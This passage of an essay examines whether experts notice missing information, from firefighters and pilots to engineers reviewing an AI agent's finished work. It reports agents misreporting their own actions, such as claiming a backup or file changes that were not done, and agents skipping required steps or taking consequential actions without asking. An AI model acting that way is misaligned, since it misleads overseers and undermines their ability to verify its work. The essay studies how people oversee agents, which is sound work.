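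The study also tried to test a theory that emotional arousal makes people notice fewer cues. It found almost no support for this, even in the 12 incidents that involved deaths and massive damage. But an officer who was too upset to notice a cue would be unlikely to report having missed it. To find missed cues, the researchers would have needed a separate record of the fire, such as video.

Sometimes the harder part may be responding to what one notices. The same paper describes research by Barton and Sutcliffe (2009) on commanders fighting wildland fires. Many had seen the signs that their plan was failing, but were too absorbed in events to stop and reconsider. Counting the cues an expert can name would not reveal this problem.

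### Officers and novices with the same reports

The US Army paid for some of the few experiments that gave experienced and less experienced people the same material. Sieck and colleagues, who helped develop the data-frame account, wanted to know whether experts would be quicker to question their frames when the facts stopped fitting. They thought novices might instead add those facts to their existing frames without much thought.

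Their first experiment reanalysed interviews with 11 officers who specialised in information operations, which include planning how an army gets its messages across to local people. A commanding officer had designated five as experts. The experts averaged about four years in this specialty and the novices about one, though both groups had long Army careers.

The officers read situation reports based on peacekeeping in Bosnia and thought aloud. In one scenario, an unresolved sewage problem at a refugee camp leads to cholera, which spreads when people move to another camp. The scenario also includes reports about supply routes and winter preparations, along with irrelevant details. After several reports, the interviewers asked each officer to describe what was going on. Coders divided these descriptions into short statements and classified them.

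Questions and expressions of doubt made up 32% of the experts' statements about understanding the situation and 37% of the novices'. The coders placed no statements from either group in the category for noticing an anomaly, such as pointing out an inconsistency or expressing surprise. The experts moved on more readily to what should be done (22% of their relevant statements, against 11% for the novices). They also used fewer qualifiers such as "maybe", which suggests they were more confident. Neither of these last two differences quite reached statistical significance.

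This counts against the idea that experts constantly question their frames, but it is weak evidence about absent cues because Sieck and colleagues had not removed anything from the reports. They also analysed only the officers' summaries, so a surprise that an officer noticed and resolved while reading might not appear. An earlier analysis of the same project's interviews found that experts were more likely to question the quality of the information, while novices tended to take it at face value. So experts may doubt a report without doubting their overall account of events.

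The next two experiments used the same 60 people. Twenty were members of the public with no military background, 23 had nearly finished training in information operations but had no field experience, and 17 had both training and field experience. Their colleagues had chosen only four of the 17 as experts, and several participants objected that information operations was too new to have any experts.

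In the first scenario, an officer must assess an Afghan governor. US forces have reports that he has met their adversaries more than once, and he once left town for two or three weeks. But he supports the current government, and much of the other evidence in his favour consists of things missing from his past: he has no military background, did not fight the Soviet occupation, has no record of involvement with militias or drugs, and has had no known ties to US adversaries in the past ten years.

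The scenario came from a real case. The officer who handled it reasoned that a hostile governor would probably show some of these signs, so he doubted the common view that the man was anti-American. He was right, but at first he guessed that the governor didn't realise how the meetings looked. It took him about two months to conclude that the governor was deliberately building bridges between rival groups. He could tell from the missing signs that one explanation was doubtful, but not which explanation was true.

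Participants with more experience were more likely to question the evidence against the governor. Of those with field experience, 77% questioned it, compared with 65% of the trainees and 45% of the public. The difference between those with field experience and the public was borderline statistically significant. The evidence in the governor's favour consisted mostly of absences. About a quarter of participants questioned it and slightly more offered an interpretation of it, regardless of experience.

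The experiment can't show that experience helps people reason about what is present but not about what is absent, because nearly all the absences favoured the governor and the evidence against him consisted mostly of things he had done. Experienced officers may simply have been more careful about accusing someone. They were also far more likely to bring up Afghan culture (53%, against 22% of trainees and 5% of the public), which would give them innocent explanations for a meeting.

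The trainees' results suggest that people may not improve steadily as they go from beginner to expert. Only 17% of the trainees considered the possibility that the governor was pro-American, compared with about half of both the public and the experienced group. A little training may make some explanations come to mind so readily that people stop looking for others, though groups this small provide only weak evidence of that.

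The other scenario included something closer to a missing event. US forces in Kosovo had been escorting buses that took Serb college students through dangerous territory. They reduced the escort from two armoured vehicles to one, and then to only a guard on the bus. Daily ridership fell from 60–80 to 50–60, and then to ten. The students' mothers were stopping them from travelling, but the Americans took a long time to discover this because they assumed college students made such decisions themselves.

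About 73% of participants treated the fall in riders as the central problem, and experience made no difference. This makes sense, because the scenario gave the numbers before and after the change, so participants didn't need experience to see that 50 students were missing.

What the experienced participants did better was to ask why the students had stopped riding, and whether somebody else was making the decision. The proportions that Sieck and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of people:

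| Group | Number of people | Asked why students had stopped | Asked whether others were deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Trainees | 23 | 1 | 2 |
| Field experience, not named as experts | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Experts | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Five of the 17 people with field experience asked each question, compared with three of the 43 without. The difference was substantial and statistically significant, but 12 of the 17 still did not ask, and "half the experts" refers to only two people. Only three participants suggested that the students' families might be responsible, and experience did not make people more likely to think of it. In the original incident, even a cultural adviser of Serb origin had not foreseen the mothers' objections.

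The questions matter because noticing an odd result is useful only if the person then tries to explain it. Sieck and colleagues took this idea from Kevin Dunbar's research on scientists. In a simulated laboratory, Dunbar gave people a mistaken hypothesis about how genes control one another and let them run experiments that contradicted it. People who tried to explain the contradictory results usually found the true mechanism, while those who kept looking for support for the hypothesis never did. Dunbar later observed biologists at work and found that the more experienced ones were more willing to abandon a hypothesis, though the very experienced sometimes discarded good data that supported their hypotheses.

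These experiments suggest that experience improves what people do once they have seen that something is wrong. Neither of the 60-person scenarios required anyone to discover a gap that the text left unmentioned. Better evidence on whether experience helps people discover such gaps comes from experiments in which researchers removed something that a professional would know should be there.

### A fault tree with missing branches

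A *fault tree* is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of Estimated Failure Probabilities to Problem Representation*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used fault trees for a car that fails to start. A full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". Participants were to imagine 100 cars that would not start and estimate how many had failed for each reason.

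Some people saw a tree with several branches removed. They should have assigned the cars from those branches to "all other problems". As an invented example, suppose a mechanic would give the following answers with the full tree, and the experimenters then remove the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches.

| Branch | Full tree | Shortened tree, with full adjustment | Shortened tree, with no allowance for missing branches |
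|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 20 | 20 | 33 |
| Starting system | 15 | – | – |
| Ignition | 20 | – | – |
| Fuel system | 20 | 20 | 33 |
| Other engine problems | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| Vandalism | 5 | – | – |
| All other problems | 10 | 50 | 17 |

The third column is correct, because removing a branch from the diagram doesn't change why cars break down. In the last column, the mechanic has divided the 100 cars among the remaining branches in the same proportions as before. The gap between 50 and 17 in the bottom row shows how much he has underestimated the missing causes.

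Fischhoff and colleagues found that both college students and experienced garage mechanics were quite insensitive to what the fault tree left out. Splitting one branch into two made people think that kind of fault was more important, whereas adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

The mechanics' result is a serious problem for the view that knowledge of a field is enough to notice what is missing. Experienced mechanics know that a bad ignition can stop a car from starting, and the tree included a category for anything it did not mention. The result also fits the explanation that omitted items fail to come to mind, because the printed branches would remind the mechanics of some faults but not others.

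But the mechanics were estimating proportions, and nobody had asked them what was missing. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three explanations for the low estimates. The first is *availability*, meaning that people don't think of the missing causes. The second is *ambiguity*, meaning that people may be unsure where an unlisted fault belongs. A mechanic might remember ignition faults but count them under "other engine problems". The third is *credibility*, meaning that if a tree seems to come from a trustworthy source, a reader might reasonably suppose that it leaves out only rare causes.

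These explanations have different implications for expertise. If people fail to think of the missing causes, mechanics should do better than students when something prompts them to draw on what they know. If the categories are ambiguous, the mechanics may not have overlooked anything, and clearer labels should largely solve the problem. If they trusted the diagram too much, their mistake was about its author, not about cars. We can't tell from the mechanics' poor estimates alone which explanation is right.

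A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject of a fault tree gave more accurate estimates and were less biased by missing branches than people who knew less, but they still did not fully adjust for what was missing. The original study instead emphasised that mechanics and students made the same mistake. Both results are possible if expertise reduces the error without removing it.

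The camera and bicycle experiments on omission neglect also suggest that experience helps, since the people who relied too much on the features they happened to read about were those who knew little about the product. Someone who knows which features matter can check whether the description includes them.

### A missing collarbone

A demonstration with radiologists suggests that the purpose of a task can affect whether experts notice something missing, even when they know what should be there. E. James Potchen showed radiologists chest X-rays, including one from a patient who lacked a collarbone. Many failed to notice the missing bone when they believed the films came from routine check-ups. They did considerably better when they believed they were looking for cancer.

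Everyone who reads chest X-rays knows that people normally have two collarbones, so ignorance can't explain the misses. The instruction to look for cancer didn't mention collarbones, but it may have made the radiologists search the whole film more carefully or reminded them that cancer can destroy bone. In the naturalistic researchers' terms, it changed their stance. They had the same knowledge when reading the films for a routine check-up, but less reason to use it.

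The demonstration used a single abnormal film, so it is a poor guide to how often radiologists miss absences in general. It also did not compare radiologists with beginners, so it is unclear whether a medical student who had just learned to count the bones in order would do better or much worse than a specialist who looks straight at the lungs. It does show that years of experience do not guarantee that an expert will see a conspicuous gap.

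### Where experience seems to help

The firefighter whose smoke stayed dark and the mechanic with a shortened fault tree both had the knowledge they needed. One difference is that the firefighter had just acted and was already expecting a particular result within a certain time. The mechanic had a diagram that somebody else had drawn, and nothing in the task required him to think about ignition. Experience probably helps most when the situation makes the expert predict something specific, and less when the expert only has to accept or assess what is on the page.

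That explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing a remembered success with a controlled experiment, and the two differ in many other ways. A fairer test would ask half the mechanics and half the students to list every reason they could think of why a car might not start, then give everyone the same shortened tree. If the mechanics had failed to think of the missing causes, making the list should help them much more than the students, who would have fewer causes to list. If the mechanics had trusted the tree too much, the list might make little difference.

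Experience seems to matter less for noticing an absence when someone has already stated or counted it. The public noticed the fall in bus riders as readily as the officers did. Experience was more useful afterwards, when people had to ask what could have caused the fall. But an employer who wants someone to find gaps that nobody has mentioned should not assume that a good investigator of known problems will also be good at finding them.

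Instructions affect which part of their knowledge experts use. An instruction to look for cancer worked better than a routine reading. In the fault-tree experiments, mechanics asked to estimate percentages relied on the branches they were shown. They would probably have answered very differently if asked to find what the tree had left out. An expert's failure to notice omissions when asked for estimates is therefore weak evidence about how they would do when asked to look for omissions.

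People also have to be able to learn the right lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein (2009), discussed in the firefighter study, use the term *zero-validity* for environments where the available cues don't reliably predict anything useful. People can work in these environments for decades without becoming good judges. The same should be true where cues are informative but nobody finds out what happened. A fire commander learns within minutes whether dark smoke meant that the water was missing the fire, and a nurse soon gets a laboratory result. But a mechanic who never hears from the customer again, or an engineer whose missing backup is never needed, may work for years without learning what the absence meant.

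## Does the skill carry over from a live scene to an agent's finished work?

The commander at the plastics factory knew roughly how soon the white smoke should appear, so he could notice when it was late. An engineer who opens an agent's finished database job did none of the work herself, and the record on her screen won't change, so a missing line about the backup never becomes overdue. In other ways her position is much better. She has time to think, she can search the record or look in storage for the backup file, and no crew is in danger while she does.

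### Where a skipped step leaves a mark

In their 2005 article on problem detection, Klein, Pliske and colleagues define a *fault* as an event that threatens to block the intended outcome. People notice faults indirectly, through *symptoms*, the disturbances that faults produce. They detect symptoms with *sensors*, which can be their own eyes or an instrument such as a fuel gauge. A reduced margin of safety also counts as a problem, for instance when a safeguard such as a backup is missing.

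In an agent's work, the fault is a skipped step, and the symptom is a file missing from storage, a source missing from a report, or an entry missing from a log. The reviewer's three sensors are the agent's summary, the trace and the work itself. The 2005 scheme includes five ways sensors differ, and they apply to the database job roughly as follows.

| | Summary | Trace | The work itself |
|---|---|---|---|
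| Coverage | Whatever the agent mentioned | Logged actions only | Only steps with lasting effects |
| Sensitivity | Low, because "updated safely" reads the same with or without a backup | High if each action has its own line, lower if the trace groups them | High for a missing file, low for a missing check |
| Timing | Usually after the job | During or after the job | After the job, sometimes only when someone needs the missing item |
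| Cost of use | Seconds | Minutes or hours | Anything from one search to redoing the job |
| Credibility | Depends on the agent's honesty and accuracy | Better if software records the actions automatically | Usually the best, if the reviewer looks in the right place |

The finished work is the most credible evidence, but it doesn't show everything. A refund may look the same whether or not the agent checked eligibility, so the reviewer needs the trace. For a backup, storage is the better place to look. A reviewer who knows what evidence a step should leave can choose where to look for it.

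Klein, Pliske and colleagues illustrate sensitivity with a temperature probe that registers nothing above 150°F, so it can't show that the temperature has reached 500°F. Similarly, a trace that summarizes forty actions as "prepared the database" can't show whether one of them was a backup.

A finished product doesn't always show the order of events. If the agent copied the data after altering it, the backup file exists but can't be used to undo the change. To find this out, the engineer would have to compare the time of the copy with the time of the first alteration.

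The effort of checking helps explain why some people seldom look beyond the final result. Judging whether a reading is credible takes knowledge of the sensor that produced it. Operators of nuclear power plants, for example, need to know which instruments are faulty and which equipment is under repair to work out the state of the plant from their displays.

The reviewer's evidence may also all come from one source. The cruiser commander could learn a lot from the silence of several ships because each had its own radar. If an agent wrote both the summary and the descriptions in the trace, their agreement shows little more than that the agent was consistent.

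### Absences and false reports

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied how delegated work goes wrong from the user's point of view. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities. They looked for *delegation failures*, in which an agent doesn't behave as the user expected, even if the task succeeds. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

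The categories do not separate absences from false reports, but a reader can use their definitions to tell the two apart in the categories that matter most here.

| Reported failure | Share of reports | What the agent did | Absence or false report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | 13.0% | Ignored an explicit instruction, such as "run tests first" | Absence, if it left out a required step |
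| Execution deviation | 11.5% | Departed from the agreed plan or expected procedure | Absence, if it skipped a step |
| Premature termination | 4.5% | Stopped before the task was complete | Absence |
| Under-escalation | 4.2% | Took a consequential action without asking | Absence of a question |
| Execution misrepresentation | 10.3% | Misreported its own actions | False report |
| Environment misrepresentation | 3.2% | Misreported what exists or what state it is in | False report |
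| Tooling misrepresentation | 3.1% | Misreported what tools it has | False report |
| Reference misrepresentation | 0.8% | Cited a source that does not support the claim | False report |

False reports make up about 17% of the total. The share of absences is less certain because the two largest absence categories also include other faults, such as steps in the wrong order. The absences in the table make up about 9% of all reports if none of the reports in those two categories concern a missing step, and about 33% if all of them do. Many of the remaining reports describe an agent doing too much. The largest category overall, at 15.4%, is agents that keep running without making progress.

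These figures don't show how often each failure happens, because users can post only about failures they noticed. A skipped step that nobody discovered is missing from the data, just as unnoticed absences are missing from interviews with experts. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, and how often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many of them had encountered it.

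Participants in the survey also recalled much less without a prompt. At the start, they had to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. When participants later read short scenarios, each category was familiar to at least one of them from experience. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Reviewers may likewise fail to think of a missing step that they would recognise at once if prompted.

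An agent can skip a step and then report having done it. One user's agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later discovered that one of them still needed the change. A false report like this is harder for a reviewer to catch than an omission. An engineer who expects a backup can notice when the agent's summary doesn't mention one, but if the agent writes "backup complete" without having made one, she will find the problem only if she looks for the file.

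Participants rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice, and stopping early as one of the less serious failures. Across all 23 categories, the failures they thought more serious tended to be the ones they thought harder to notice. But only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and they were judging written scenarios, so the ratings show what they expected to miss rather than what they would actually miss.

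### Why knowing the task should help

An engineer who has changed many databases knows the steps and the traces they leave. She may know that backing up a database of a certain size takes twenty minutes. If the whole job took three, the agent can't have made a full backup, even if it reported making one. The fire captain relied on the same sort of knowledge when expecting a hot room to be noisy. Someone who knew only the rule "always make a backup" would have to trust the agent's report.

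Finished work may also be easier to judge than a fire because it does not change. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, discuss a 1992 review by James Shanteau of professions in which experienced people do or don't become skilled. Shanteau found real expertise in several groups, including livestock judges, soil judges and photo interpreters, and thought that people do better when the thing they are judging stays the same.

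People can also learn which source of information to trust. One participant in Mittal and colleagues' study, whose agent had made unwanted changes, now always reads the *diff*, a line-by-line list of what changed in the files, instead of relying on the agent's summary. The habit is sensible, but a diff reveals unwanted changes much better than missing ones, because a step the agent never took may leave no line in it.

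In the same survey, people who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice, on a five-point scale, than people who only considered it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, but the difference could also arise because everyone in the experienced group had found out about the failure at least once.

### When the agent works differently

The engineer's expectations come from how people do the job, and an agent may do it well in a different way. Suppose she expects a copy of the data in the usual folder, but the agent used the hosting company's snapshot feature, which saves the state of the whole database somewhere else. The data is safe even though the file she expected is missing. If agents often do this, a missing file is weaker evidence that the agent skipped the backup.

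Repeated false alarms could also teach her to ignore missing files. She can reduce this risk by asking whether anyone could restore the old data, rather than whether the agent followed her usual steps. To do this, she has to understand what each step is for. This approach works less well when a step matters in its own right, as when a law requires an agent to get a customer's consent.

### Pilots and machine advice

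A fire commander forms his own picture of what is happening, whereas a reviewer often starts with the agent's, because the summary describes an orderly, successful job. Klein, Pliske and colleagues predicted that people would detect a problem more slowly if they started from a computer's picture. Most of the relevant evidence comes from aviation and is older than the prediction.

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to change a flight's route around bad weather. All the pilots could sketch routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and timing. Ten pilots had only this tool. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met their limits on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem. Each pilot worked through the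 same four cases.

In the third case, storms lay across the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and automatically suggested a route between two severe storms that might merge. One of the ten pilots who only sketched chose this route, compared with three of those who could ask for suggestions and four of those who received one automatically. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

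The first case provides firmer evidence. Of the 20 pilots with access to computer suggestions, 18 took the computer's route, compared with two of the ten who only sketched. Six of those ten chose a route further from the storm, and this difference between the groups was statistically significant. Drawing a route leg by leg made them zoom in on the point where it passed close to the storm, which led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the whole route on a national map and thought it seemed fine. Both routes were reasonable, so these pilots had not made a mistake, but they had apparently not considered that the forecast might be wrong.

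The computer's plan made no allowance for error in the forecast. Every airline pilot knows that forecasts can be wrong, and these pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, but their experience had no apparent relationship to how well they did. The experiment suggests that people may fail to use what they know when they are given a finished plan.

In the Texas case, the pilots who received an automatic suggestion still considered alternatives. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of the ten who only sketched. Several rejected a western route because of turbulence near the end, then accepted the computer's eastern route by default. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. A reviewer could make a similar mistake by checking an agent's work carefully for one kind of fault and then accepting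 everything else.

The computer's suggestions also helped. In another case, 19 of the 20 pilots with access to them took the better northern route, while four of the ten who only sketched went south into headwinds. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Some of the pilots who only sketched had never looked at the wind display, so a picture people build themselves can still be incomplete.

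Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied a task closer to approving an agent's work, in which automation proposes an action and the pilot must accept or reject it. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially when short of time. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

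Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to look at particular instruments to confirm what they already expect. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example in which the flight computer unexpectedly removes information. On some aircraft, when the pilot selects a different runway, the computer deletes the altitude limits for the descent, because the designers assumed that the aircraft would approach the new runway from another direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to meet those limits. Pilots often don't notice that the limits are gone because they have no reason to check.

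An engineer could miss something in the same way. She may look for the backup and the new tables but never check whether the agent also removed the rules about who can read them. She knows these rules should be there, but nothing about the job reminds her of them.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied what they called *omission errors*, in which people fail to respond to a problem because an automated system has not alerted them to it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid missed a problem, the students who had only their flight instruments responded to it far more often. The silence of a good alarm is some reassurance, but people still need to read the instruments. Similarly, "all tests passed" is good evidence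 about whatever the tests cover, but it is not evidence that a backup exists if no test checks for one.

In a related experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, professional pilots flew simulated flights with automation that created opportunities for such errors. When they later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not appeared. Readers in Bower and colleagues' experiments made much the same mistake when they "recognised" steps that a story had left out. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, it had no significant effect, so perhaps careful people simply feel more accountable.

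A 1999 simulator experiment described by Olson comes closest to testing the 2005 prediction about speed. One system loaded air traffic control instructions directly into the aircraft's computers. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude *above* them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to intervene or tried to fix the wrong thing, such as an autopilot they presumed was faulty.

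This result supports the prediction, but the system entered data rather than assessing the situation. Layton and colleagues used a computer that offered a plan, but they studied which routes pilots chose rather than how quickly pilots became suspicious. A direct test seems to be missing. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same trace with several steps missing, let only one group read the agent's summary first, and measure how long each group takes to voice a doubt.

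### Whether reviewers can learn what is missing

Kahneman and Klein wrote their paper together because they came from opposing traditions. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while Klein studied experts who used it successfully. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and people can learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. They argue that fighting fires and caring for sick babies provide such cues, while predicting the prices of individual shares does not.

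Reviewing one agent on one kind of job may be fairly regular, especially if software records every action in the same format, but a new model or a change to the logging could make an old cue useless. Over the 18 months that Mittal and colleagues studied, the share of users' failure reports about agents departing from instructions, plans or expected procedures fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about wasted resources and stopping at the wrong time rose. These are changes in what people posted and may partly reflect larger tasks, but a reviewer who learned the work in early 2025 might now be looking for the wrong faults.

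Feedback is the bigger problem, because the engineer seldom hears about a job again after she approves it. Suppose the agent skips ten backups in a year and she catches four. She learns of only one of the six she missed, when somebody needs the data. She then knows of five skipped backups and caught four of them, so she may believe she catches 80% when she actually catches 40%.

Feedback can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term *wicked environments* for places where this happens. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his hunches but did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. Feedback can also mislead a reviewer, because every approval that leads to no complaint can look like proof of good judgment, although she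 doesn't cause the defects she misses.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so the reviewer can't rely much on her own. Confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is. An agent's account may be highly consistent because the same agent wrote all of it, and this could make the reviewer sure that nothing is missing.

Being good at a task doesn't guarantee being good at reviewing it, either. Kahneman and Klein describe *fractionated expertise*, in which professionals are skilled at some parts of their work but not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Likewise, an excellent database engineer could be average at reviewing other people's database work and poor at reviewing an agent's.

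The engineer's employer could improve her feedback by having someone check every required step in a random sample of approved jobs. If she learned within a day or two which steps she had missed, she would have some chance of learning to notice them. Checking only jobs that later caused trouble would be much less useful, because those failures may surface months after she has forgotten what she saw.

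## How often do reviewers catch what an agent left out?

Until recently, anyone asking this question had to extrapolate from studies of pilots, radiologists and simulated emergencies. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began giving people AI-written work with known faults and counting how many of the faults they caught. Most of these experiments use computer code or medical notes. None seems to have asked people to find a step missing from an agent's trace, so the closest evidence concerns faults in the finished work.

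### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments. In it, 36 people had a coding agent write six short Python functions of the kind a gym might use, such as one that adds up members' charges. A written brief set out the requirements for each function, and participants could reopen it at any time. The agent put its code straight into the file, and participants could read the code, change it, run it on their own examples, or question the agent about it. Each function had to pass a set of automatic checks before they handed it over, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

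In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the less obvious requirements but still passed the checks. In the rest, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. Each participant saw each kind of code once in each of two rounds. Between the rounds, they saw the results for their first three functions.

Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. Beginners in Python fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact figures for skill level are uncertain because participants rated themselves, and only six were beginners and seven advanced. Knowing Python seems to have helped more than being used to delegating, since people who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did.

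Participants were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After they saw their first-round results, their average confidence on tasks with a silent defect fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

Time was a better guide to whether participants caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on repairs. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they caught it (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a point more thorough out of five on the task where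 they caught it. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a fault may have made them feel thorough.

### Where the checking stopped

To find out why the catch rate was only 39%, Dissanayake and colleagues went through what participants had run, edited and asked in each of the 71 cases.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
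| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading the code and editing it directly.

In about two-thirds of the 43 misses, the participant never got as far as testing a particular requirement. In six of these cases they relied on the compulsory checks alone, and in 23 they did something generic, such as rerunning the example in the brief or asking the agent to check its code. In the remaining misses, five participants tested a sensible risk that was not the real one, five produced revealing evidence but did not see what it meant, and four recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

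The billing function shows why generic checks are weak. It had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code treated a refund like a cancellation and ignored it. With invented amounts, four possible tests would come out like this:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Approved charge of 40, cancelled charge of 25 | 40 | 40 |
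| Approved charge of 40, refund of 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Approved charge of 40, refund of 40 | 0 | 40 |

The test with a cancelled charge is reasonable, but the faulty code passes it. Only a refund exposes the defect, and a full refund shows it most clearly, because a fully refunded member should have a total of zero.

The refund test reveals the omission by producing a 40 where there should be a 0. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they had such evidence. A result like this is an expectancy violation, similar to the one at the plastics factory, where the commander had aimed the hoses and knew what the smoke should do next. Participants were less successful at choosing a test that could expose the defect. The brief mentioned refunds, so they did not have to think of testing them unaided, but they may have read that line and assumed the agent had dealt with it.

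One participant did notice something closer to an absent cue. The function that merged duplicate class labels was supposed to ignore capitalization, but the example in the brief didn't test this. The participant saw the gap and ran a test, which the code failed. Others accepted passing results as sufficient. One said of the tests and the compulsory checks, "When both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

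Participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They did extra checking about as often as before (about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second), but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. One participant who had failed a task in the first round said the failure suggested there might be a trap in the questions. Naturalistic researchers would call this a change of stance, though practice with the interface and the agent could also explain the improvement.

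### After a visible failure

An obvious failure may make people more alert. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person said that an AI's citation of an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came between the failure and the defect.

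The alarm may wear off after a single success, but the evidence is thin. The 11 cases came from six people, and the two groups had only two tasks in common. The difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty, but it was only narrowly significant in the main test (p = 0.046).

The 1 in 11 is also oddly low. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round caught about 40% of silent defects. If wariness after a failure simply wore off, people should return to about that rate, not fall to 9%. Perhaps seeing a failure followed by a success made them more trusting than they had been at the start, as if the agent had been fixed. Or the six people may just have been unlucky. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive and recommend larger studies that vary the timing of the warning.

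### Omissions and wrong actions

The silent defects were not all omissions. An appendix describes each one, which makes it possible to sort them.

| Function | What the agent's code did wrong | Caught | Did the code leave something out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | Yes |
| Waiting list | Kept the first request listed for a member, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 | Arguably, a comparison of times |
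| Equipment | Kept the first reading listed for a machine, not the latest one | 4 of 12 | Arguably, a comparison of times |
| Labels | Merged "HIIT" with "hiit", then separated them again when sorting | 6 of 12 | No |
| Attendance | Treated a member's check-in to a second class as a duplicate | 3 of 12 | No |
| Timetable | Merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | No |

If only the billing defect counts as an omission, participants caught 75% of omissions and 32% of the other defects. If the two missing comparisons also count, the figures are 51% and 28%. Either way, omissions look easier to catch, the opposite of what research on omission neglect would suggest.

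But the order reverses if we look at the output instead of the code. The billing function outputs a wrong number, with no entry missing. The attendance function's output clearly has a gap, because a member who went to two classes is missing from one of the lists. Participants caught the attendance defect in 25% of cases and the others in 42%.

Six tasks are too few to show whether reviewers catch omissions and wrong actions at different rates, even if everyone agreed on which defects were which. If three were omissions and three were wrong actions, there would be 20 ways to divide the tasks into those groups, so the omissions would have the three highest catch rates by chance one time in 20. The chance that either group would have the three highest rates is one in ten. The tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the timetable defect depended on a single symbol, "less than or equal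 to" in place of "less than". A proper comparison would need dozens of defects, with each omission paired with a wrong action in the same piece of work.

### Missing conditions in generated checks

Some software teams try to save reviewers from reading all the code by having an AI write *assertions*, short lines that raise an error if a function's result breaks a rule. Reviewers then judge the assertions instead. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers ten functions each, with an AI-written assertion for every function, and asked whether each assertion was correct.

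Programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent but leaned towards accepting. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale of 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong. They spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they rejected and 97 seconds on the ones they accepted.

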